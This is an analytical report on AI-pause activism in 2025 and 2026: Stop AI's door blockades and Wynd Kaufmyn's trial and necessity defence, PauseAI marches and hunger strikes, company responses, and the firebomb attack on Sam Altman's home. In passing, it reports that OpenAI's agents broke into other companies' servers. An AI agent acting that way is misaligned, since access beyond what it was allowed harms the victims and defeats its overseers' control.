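On the afternoon of 22 February 2025, Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, stood outside OpenAI's headquarters with a bullhorn and announced that the group was going to lock the doors. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, recorded him arguing that a company that admits its product could kill everyone should not exist. Guido Reichstadter, the group's other founder, told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, an argument the group later took to court. He then chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them with several others.

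The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* gives the fullest account of what happened next, from the prosecution's side. OpenAI called 911 to have the protesters removed. Officers told them they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests, although the group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest.

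The offices were closed that day because it was a Saturday. KALW (2025), another local radio station, later described three members chaining themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, which may refer to one of the earlier blockades. In February the chain was on the doors rather than on people, and few employees would have been trying to get in. The empty offices made the blockade less harmful, but also made it harder to argue that the blockade had prevented anything.

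### Three defendants and one trial

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught for about 40 years at City College of San Francisco. None denied blocking OpenAI's doors. They told KQED that they were taking misdemeanour charges to court to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI promised that the trial would be "the first time in human history" that a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI.

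Thubron reported in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that Reichstadter, who was on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, expected the trial that month. The court later set a date in early December, then moved it to 29 January 2026. Kaufmyn's trial did not end until June.

The group got its widest publicity of the period from a subpoena. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an order to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and in December a judge quashed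 the subpoena. Kaufmyn told the local news site Gazetteer SF that she still hoped to issue another when her trial began (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

By then she was the only one of the three on trial. Kirchner had failed to appear at the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. He had left Stop AI and then disappeared, and nobody in the group had seen him by the time of Kaufmyn's trial.

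A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises after his earlier arrest, but on 3 December 2025 he announced on X that he would go on protesting there. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day and took him to the county jail, where he was still being held without bond a day later. He was free again by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and stood beside her on the steps of City Hall. Although he had left Stop AI in 2025, Gazetteer SF still counted him among its affiliates. It described Kaufmyn as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had judged Reichstadter by then. It is unclear whether prosecutors dropped the charges against him, settled them or still have them open. Kaufmyn's was the first jail sentence, although Reichstadter had already spent days in jail for protesting against AI without being convicted.

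Stop AI had hoped the trial would serve as a public hearing on extinction, but it began almost unnoticed. Kaufmyn had learned only the previous Thursday that she had to appear. About 20 supporters, most of them in red, came to a press conference an hour before court, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The jury had convicted Kaufmyn, then 68, on four counts:

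- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

The last of these sounds worse than what happened. Its section of California's penal code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave, and prosecutors themselves described people sitting in front of a door.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed one of the four counts, interfering with a business, "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He may have done so because the law behind that charge exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. News reports in August still listed interference with a business among the offences for which she was in jail.

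Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. With credit for good conduct she had to serve seven days, and she entered jail on 14 August. The sentence also included fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

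### Could necessity excuse the blockade?

Kaufmyn's defence was necessity, the argument that a crime is excusable because it prevented a greater harm. The textbook example is a lost hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction on the subject, CALCRIM No. 3403, sets out six things that a defendant has to prove:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
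2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed it too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

She must show that each of these is more likely true than not, or the defence fails. If a defendant has no substantial evidence on one of the points, the judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury.

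Parts of the list favored Kaufmyn. Nobody accused her of helping to create the danger. Her belief looks sincere, since she was willing to go to jail for it. Reichstadter also seems sincere, since he had moved across the country, away from his two teenage children, because he thought he was protecting their future. A locked door at a closed office is also a very small harm if the alternative is human extinction.

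The emergency is much harder to establish. In November 2025, nine months after the blockade, Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Even that is far less immediate than the danger to the hiker in the blizzard. Reichstadter answered that the companies are pushing everyone towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". This argument has some merit, because if nobody can see the point of no return coming, a person who waits for an unmistakable emergency will act too late. But if a court accepted it, it is difficult to see where the court could set a limit, because anyone who sincerely fears a catastrophe of uncertain date could then claim an emergency at any time.

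Kaufmyn also had reasons that concerned the present. Speaking from jail to Democracy Now! for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said that AI might eventually kill everyone, but also blamed it for mass surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza. If she is right about the causes, those harms are already happening, so timing is not an issue. But that does not show that sitting in front of OpenAI's door on a Saturday would have prevented any of them.

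The requirement that she had no lawful alternative seems to me the weakest part of her defense. The best evidence against her is that the police offered to let her protest on the sidewalk. PauseAI and ControlAI were also acting on much the same fear by marching and lobbying politicians. Activists can reply that the instruction asks for an *adequate* alternative, and that years of letters and marches have not stopped any company. American courts have generally rejected that reply. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which involved protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American aid to El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that people who break a law to protest against something other than that law can never plead necessity, partly because they can always ask Congress to change its policy. The ruling does not bind California's own courts, but its reasoning fits Stop AI's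 case well. Kaufmyn came close to conceding the point after her conviction, when she said that the group was turning from the companies to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

The remaining question is what a reasonable person would have believed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, testified for the defence. An expert like Russell can help persuade a jury that the danger is real. Altman's testimony might have done the same, since Kaufmyn liked to cite his remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". But the jury would also have had to believe that blocking the door was necessary to prevent the harm. Stop AI's members often quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. A juror could accept that estimate and still not see how putting a chain on a closed office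 would lower the risk. Reichstadter himself described the blockades' achievement as attention "around the world". The publicity may have been worth having, but the necessity defence excuses acts that prevent a harm, and drawing attention to a harm falls well short of preventing it.

The jury probably got to consider at least some of this. Kaufmyn said she had expected a better verdict because of Russell's testimony, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected her argument that her actions were necessary. It is uncertain whether Judge Begert instructed the jurors that they could acquit her on that ground. They could have heard an expert describe the danger without being told that it could excuse a crime, and the guilty verdict doesn't show whether they weighed the defence and rejected it or never had it before them.

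Even so, Stop AI got further with Russell than Elon Musk's lawyers did. In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making company, they wanted Russell to tell the jury about the risks of AI, including extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited him to "the risks I've found credible", as NTD reports in *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. But the two cases raised different questions. Musk was accusing his former partners of looting a non-profit, and a jury can decide that without considering whether AI will cause human extinction.

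### Public safety or peaceful protest

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict sent "a resounding message" that protesters may not endanger the public to further their cause. She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest. This second point is stronger, because officers had offered the group a place to continue the same protest a few feet away, and Kaufmyn was prosecuted for what she did after that. Chaining a building's doors could be dangerous with people inside, but Jenkins's statement does not identify anyone the protesters put at risk.

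Kaufmyn's supporters see her as a retired teacher jailed for sitting down. Russell said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and that it was more unreasonable to let private companies go on creating substantial risks for private gain. He and others who defend her cause do not necessarily endorse chaining doors. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, went further when he spoke outside City Hall before the trial, urging people to take direct, non-violent action immediately and saying the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group.

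Some admirers have compared Kaufmyn to Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus. Both were willing to accept arrest, but Parks broke the rule she objected to, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. The same difference troubled the court in *Schoon*. It does not make Kaufmyn's protest wrong, but it helps explain why a court could convict her without taking any view on AI.

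At first she told Gazetteer SF that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", and she spoke elsewhere of a wave of grief that her fellow citizens had not understood the danger. By August she felt more vindicated. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories had signed a letter warning that AI's abilities could outrun human understanding and control, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a pause. Her jail term also drew more attention than her trial. One local outlet had come to hear her before court, but a national news programme interviewed her while she was in jail.

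Kaufmyn, meanwhile, hoped above all that Stop AI's new campaign at City Hall would win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. She knew him from her years as a labour organiser at City College, and he had once come to her divorce party.

### The day Anthropic went public

Stop AI continued to protest against the companies. On 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, members sang outside its San Francisco headquarters about the AI race and the end of privacy. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) also reports that some protesters were worried about what would happen if an AI bubble burst.

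On 19 November, a larger crowd of more than 100 people stood outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company's shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* calls it the largest public offering ever. Many of the protesters had a more specific demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Another group protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

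Several of the San Francisco protesters had worked in AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted the company to lobby governments and work with its competitors to get RSI banned completely. He thought Anthropic was one of the few companies that might achieve RSI by 2027. "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," he said of the people buying shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, compared the project to the work of a comic-book villain. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried that public shareholders would push Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals. Krueger, who was also there, doubted that the protest would change many Anthropic employees' minds.

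The protesters could quote Anthropic's own paperwork for the listing, in which the company stated that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper guardrails. Anthropic also accepted there that letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised would not be safe. The company and the protesters agreed about a good deal of the danger but disagreed about whether a company that believes this should keep building AI. Anthropic held that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

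By the afternoon most of the crowd had gone, and members of Stop AI held a sit-in that blocked the front doors to the lobby. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, published that day by the local news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported seeing at least four people in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m., including Reichstadter. The remaining protesters chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of the four away, and the police then formed a line across the entrance. A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. They have been accused of blocking a door, and no court has yet ruled on the accusation.

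If any of them pleads necessity, they will have stronger evidence of danger than Kaufmyn had. Since her blockade, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers, and Anthropic has used the word "existential" in a document for investors. But it will be harder than before to argue that they had no lawful alternative, because more than 100 people protested at the same building that day and the police arrested the few who blocked the doors.

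## Marches and hunger strikes for a pause

Two days after police arrested four people at Anthropic's doors in November 2026, a much larger crowd marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street to call for a pause in AI development. Such marches attract far more people than blockades do, and they are the most disruptive kind of protest that PauseAI's rules allow its volunteers. A few activists have taken the more extreme but still legal step of going on hunger strike.

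### Five marches in 2026

| Date | City | Organisers | Demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | AI chief executives should publicly support a pause | About 300 |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Each company should promise to pause if all the others do | Up to 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | The same promise | About 400 |
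| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | A moratorium on more advanced AI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug, with more than 30 partners | Regulation, and a halt to new data centres | Hundreds |

Stop the AI Race is now the name of a group as well as the March protest. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, leads the group.

These counts are rough. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers in February. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and also reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, which included a public discussion after the march. PauseAI has used both numbers. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered "thousands", which no other account supports.

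Trazzi put the March crowd at nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts it between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported about 400 people in July, while the novelist Robin Sloan, who was there, described a crowd "in the low hundreds". For November, ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, give a figure of 1,000. But Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), published on the day, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* report only "hundreds".

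The February march went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and its speakers had little in common. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Irina Tavera of PauseAI compared AI with nuclear weapons and said that countries can choose to cooperate. Anthropic was in a very public dispute with the Pentagon that week, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following it, so the organisers had evidently reached people who don't read AI news.

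The July marchers in San Francisco carried signs about extinction and "slop", and also worried about rents and layoffs. Trazzi led them in swearing at Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. There was also a marching band, and Sloan found the mood "goofy and polite" despite the swearing.

By the autumn the London groups had turned from the companies to the government. The November and December marches followed the same route to Downing Street two weeks apart, but their demands were different. The November marchers Yeni Şafak quoted talked about extinction, and one of them, a 60-year-old called Alastair, said nobody would win the race. In December a bookkeeper named Jacqueline told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs, farmland and water while the people at the top got rich. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, stolen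 copyright, surveillance and environmental damage, and calls for democratic oversight. It mentions neither extinction nor a pause in training. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports the organisers' claim that the December march was one of the largest ever held against AI, which may be true because few such marches have been large. The police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills.

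A company could meet the demand of the February march in London, or of either San Francisco march, with a press release. Trazzi's group asks each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. That condition leaves an executive little room to object that competition forces him to keep going. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* described the March protest as a call for a complete stop to AI development, which is much more than the group asks for.

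The promise would not stop anything by itself, though, because if every company promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all keep training while they wait. Somebody would have to set a date, decide which models count and check that nobody was cheating. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* questions whether anyone could check, because training happens out of sight and needs only a data centre with the right hardware. PauseAI UK argues that governments could control the supply chain for advanced AI chips because it runs through so few places.

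### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles very roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in the 8.7 months between the February and November marches. Starting from 300 people, that would give about 710. PauseAI UK got about 1,000, so its crowd doubled in around five months. Starting from 500, the expected figure is nearly 1,200, and attendance took almost nine months to double. The lower starting figure is fairer because it leaves out people who came only to the discussion. If the "hundreds" reported in newspapers were really 700, growth from 300 matched the seven-month rate almost exactly.

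Earlier protests fit the rule less well. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and eight months later there were 300. The rule would have predicted little more than a doubling. But according to PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug supplied half of the February crowd. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, told the Westminster Extra that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Two people are too few to calculate a reliable growth rate from, because one more would have raised attendance by half.

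The claim is about right for 2026 and, if anything, an understatement. But it is based on only a few events, and the largest followed an unusually frightening autumn.

Doubling every seven months may be too slow for PauseAI UK, which has imagined a march of a million people through Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Getting from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, until late 2032. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic brought many people into the movement, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of this decade. The group's hopes therefore depend on an alarming event that brings people in all at once, and on an organisation that is ready to receive them.

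September 2026 tested that idea on a small scale. In the week of Coxon's warning, volunteer sign-ups to the international PauseAI jumped from about 100 a week to 681. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, according to *Pull the plug*, the Guardian report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Foot writes that "tens of thousands" signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The two figures presumably measure different things, since far more people will leave an email address than volunteer. About 1,000 people marched in London ten weeks later. Even if all of them had joined in that rush, no more than about one in twenty of the new supporters turned out.

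These people arrived when PauseAI was short of money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. The international body had always paid the chapter's bills, but would do so only until the end of June 2026. After that, each national chapter had to raise its own money. Weeks before the deadline, the British chapter had raised about £5,000. It was still running in November, when it held its biggest march. The international body had expected its own funds to run out in October.

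### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had fasted before, over climate change. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm he said they had already done, and delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. He fasted for 30 days. Morgan writes that Business Insider and The Verge covered the strike, but Anthropic did not respond.

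Trazzi started a second strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to stop. He told Dazed magazine that he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis "might actually do" within a couple of weeks. Trazzi said a colleague passed the letter on to Hassabis. He ended his strike in the second week of September after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet continued for a while but stopped before Reichstadter did. DeepMind did not respond either.

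Some people who share the strikers' fears thought the strikes were a mistake. They argued that no company would abandon its main business because a few outsiders were fasting, and that nobody should risk their life without a convincing explanation of how it would help. Others thought Anthropic was a sensible choice because many of its employees already worry about safety, and a hunger striker at the entrance might start arguments among them. If there were such arguments, they had no visible effect on the company's plans.

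Elliot Callender, who is 22, began the next strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. Marketplace had met him earlier at the San Francisco picnic about slowing AI down. His main demand is that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", as Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports. But he also published eight conditions, and meeting any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them:

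1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. It would have to explain instrumental convergence, say how long researchers have discussed extinction and describe the Hugging Face incident.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
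4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop RSI within the United States.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human thinking.
6. Somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits that he has set for himself.

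The last four items on Callender's list don't depend on what Anthropic does, and two of them let him stop whenever he judges that he should. The list is much more cautious than his talk of going without food for 40 days or more, which he said would be "bad press for Anthropic". The warning is the only item the company could easily grant. Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so Callender is in effect asking it to tell its customers the same thing more bluntly. If it agrees, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

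A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. Callender was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day.

### Are marches enough?

That day, Mission Local asked whether the movement was ready for more drastic action. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and their willingness to take drastic measures. Someone who says AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, but protests on only one Saturday in six months, does not seem to believe it. Hunger strikers and blockaders can at least say they are acting as if the emergency were real.

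But high stakes don't make a tactic effective. If blocking a door drives away potential supporters of a pause, a greater danger strengthens the case against blocking it. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI holds roughly this view, and he could share all of Reichstadter's beliefs about AI without contradicting it. They disagree on the practical question of how the public and politicians react.

The two men best known for the 2025 strikes have since taken different approaches to protest. Trazzi told Dazed that getting more people to risk their bodies or freedom was "the goal", but he went on to organise marches. Reichstadter joined the one in March, but in November Pho saw police lead him away in handcuffs from Anthropic's lobby doors.

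Activists who favour disruption can point to the attention it gets. In September 2026 a member of Pull the Plug stood on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and told the audience that, at best, the men in charge of the technology were "completely incompetent". The clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked it up. No march against AI has drawn more than about 1,000 people. However, liking a clip takes little effort, and the largest known jump in volunteers followed a resignation and a run of bad news that activists had not arranged.

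The most concrete result that PauseAI UK claims came from a letter signed by more than 60 British politicians in August 2025. The letter complained that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, after the company failed to give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter contributed to this. The timing fits, but Google may have intended to give access anyway.

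The argument is also about whom to recruit. Transformer's article on "normies" describes the marchers of March 2026 as very earnest, mostly men and nearly all white, and suggests that the AI safety field may not succeed unless it attracts a wider range of people. Some people in the field are nervous about this. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that they treat the public like "a wild and crazy god" whom it would be risky to wake. She thinks the danger is small. Public demand for clumsy regulation doesn't frighten her, because she considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much.

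A broader movement may be harder to hold together, though. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an interviewee named Rogers says climate campaigners disagree about many things but all want to slow and reverse global warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such shared goal. Regulation is a vague enough demand for all of them to support, as they did in London on 5 December, but a law on copyright or water use could satisfy many of those marchers without restricting the training of frontier AI.

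The wider coalition did not obviously draw a bigger crowd. More than 30 organisations supported the December march, including Amnesty International UK and Women in Safe AI, and Anews reports that people travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. But press reports put the turnout in the hundreds, while PauseAI UK had drawn perhaps 1,000 people a fortnight earlier with one narrow demand. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some people will not march twice in two weeks, but it gives PauseAI little reason to weaken its message to attract more people.

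### What the companies said and did

AI companies have seldom answered the protesters directly, but their leaders have talked about pausing. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in AI development, and he replied, "I think so." PauseAI describes his answer as support for a pause in principle, and in February its marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same.

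This is close to the statement Trazzi had sought with his hunger strike four months earlier. The strike may not have prompted it, since Hassabis was answering a journalist's question and may have held that view all along. His answer also did not commit Google to anything, and Stop the AI Race kept asking for a formal promise.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied whether or not its rivals stopped too. It could still make the promise Trazzi wants, which would apply only if everyone stopped. But the decision gave activists who had thought of Anthropic as the cautious company less reason to think so.

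A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, raised that decision again on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. Davis connects the statement with Anthropic's disclosure to investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed. Not all of them supported a pause, since some were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and might sign because they think Anthropic is hypocritical and should stop warning people.

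On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders moved closer to the marchers' position. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). PauseAI also wants development to wait for proof of safety, but it wants the pause to start now, under a treaty, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let companies keep training until they reached limits they had set themselves.

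They would also have to agree on how to measure the line. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity scores and offered to work together. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

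Neither company presented any of this as a response to the protesters outside its offices. OpenAI had a more obvious reason to think about limits, since its own agents had broken into other companies' servers that summer. The British government also had a more obvious reason than the protests to change its position. Miller complained in February that it had not even opened a consultation on AI safety. By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for urgent AI regulation, after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

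## The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home and the fear of violence

The blockaders, marchers and hunger strikers put hardly anyone but themselves at risk, but two other cases involve violence or the fear of it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, who had disappeared that morning. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder. There is no report of a conviction in either case.

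### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI said that in the week of 17 November 2025, Kirchner assaulted a member who would not give him access to the group's funds. The member was Matthew Hall, the group's leader. Kirchner also renounced non-violence, and Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on people who work for AI companies. Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police it was worried and expelled him. When members met him later on the day of the alleged assault, he accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They did not think he was about to hurt anyone.

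They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The Atlantic reports that just before 4 a.m. the next day, he announced on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Members then found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He was due in court that day over the OpenAI blockades but did not appear.

Shortly before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post that reproduces Wired's report, describes a police radio recording that included the suspect's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at OpenAI's sites. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He’s Armed* reports a stronger allegation, that he threatened to shoot and kill employees. OpenAI told staff to stay indoors, take off their badges when they left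 and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

These accounts don't fit together very well. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, yet it had alerted the police and taken steps to warn the security departments of the big AI companies. The 911 call may have only passed on Hall's fear, which people then repeated as a threat. Or Kirchner may have said something to someone outside the group. He was still missing in July 2026, and no attack on OpenAI had followed. In his absence, no court has tested the alleged assault or threat.

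His motive is also unclear. Futurism describes a 27-year-old who had helped start a non-violent group and grew angry that it was achieving too little, too slowly. He worried about extinction, but he also said in a 2024 Stop AI press release that he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries and doing their jobs. Wynd Kaufmyn, who blockaded OpenAI with him, told The Atlantic that he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders".

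In a statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner "in the strongest possible terms" and said it wished no harm on anyone, including the people developing superintelligence. It closed with a message telling him that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything irreversible. The last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this ending badly inappropriate, given that hundreds of people had spent the day afraid that Kirchner might hurt them.

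PauseAI US mainly stressed that it was a different organisation. It said it checks the signs at its protests and rejects some, such as those that show blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. It also confirmed that its 2024 protest with Kirchner took place before he founded Stop AI.

### The attack on 10 April 2026

Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, a Houston suburb, attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. The fullest public account of what he allegedly did is an FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The agent wrote it to obtain an arrest warrant, so it contains only the prosecution's side and only part of the evidence.

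According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco, where Altman owns two neighbouring houses. At about 3:37 a.m. on Friday 10 April he threw a firebomb at them, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and ran away. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document. Nobody was hurt. By early May officials had not said whether Altman had been at home.

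The document is the main evidence of a connection between the attack and fear of AI. It had three parts, and the affidavit quotes a little from each:

1. The first part, "Your Last Warning", had Moreno-Gama's name under the title. In it he wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill he had to "lead by example". It listed names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors.
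2. The second part was called "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". It discussed the danger of AI to humanity.
3. The third part was a letter to Altman, in case he survived. "If by some miracle you live," it said, he should take that as a sign from the divine to redeem himself.

He also seems to have emailed a version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

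The affidavit gives little more than the title of the part about extinction. This shows that Moreno-Gama, if he wrote it, connected the attack with extinction. The affidavit leaves out how he got from a danger to humanity to a plan to kill a particular man, the reasoning that would best help readers judge how far other people's warnings influenced him. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that he asked others to join "his movement". If prosecutors paraphrased him accurately, he may have seen himself as starting something new rather than acting for an existing group.

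Police have also looked into whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. A young woman telephoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the same hotel the next day. The authorities have not explained why he went to Redding. By June police had not identified the woman. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative might have made it without knowing about his plans.

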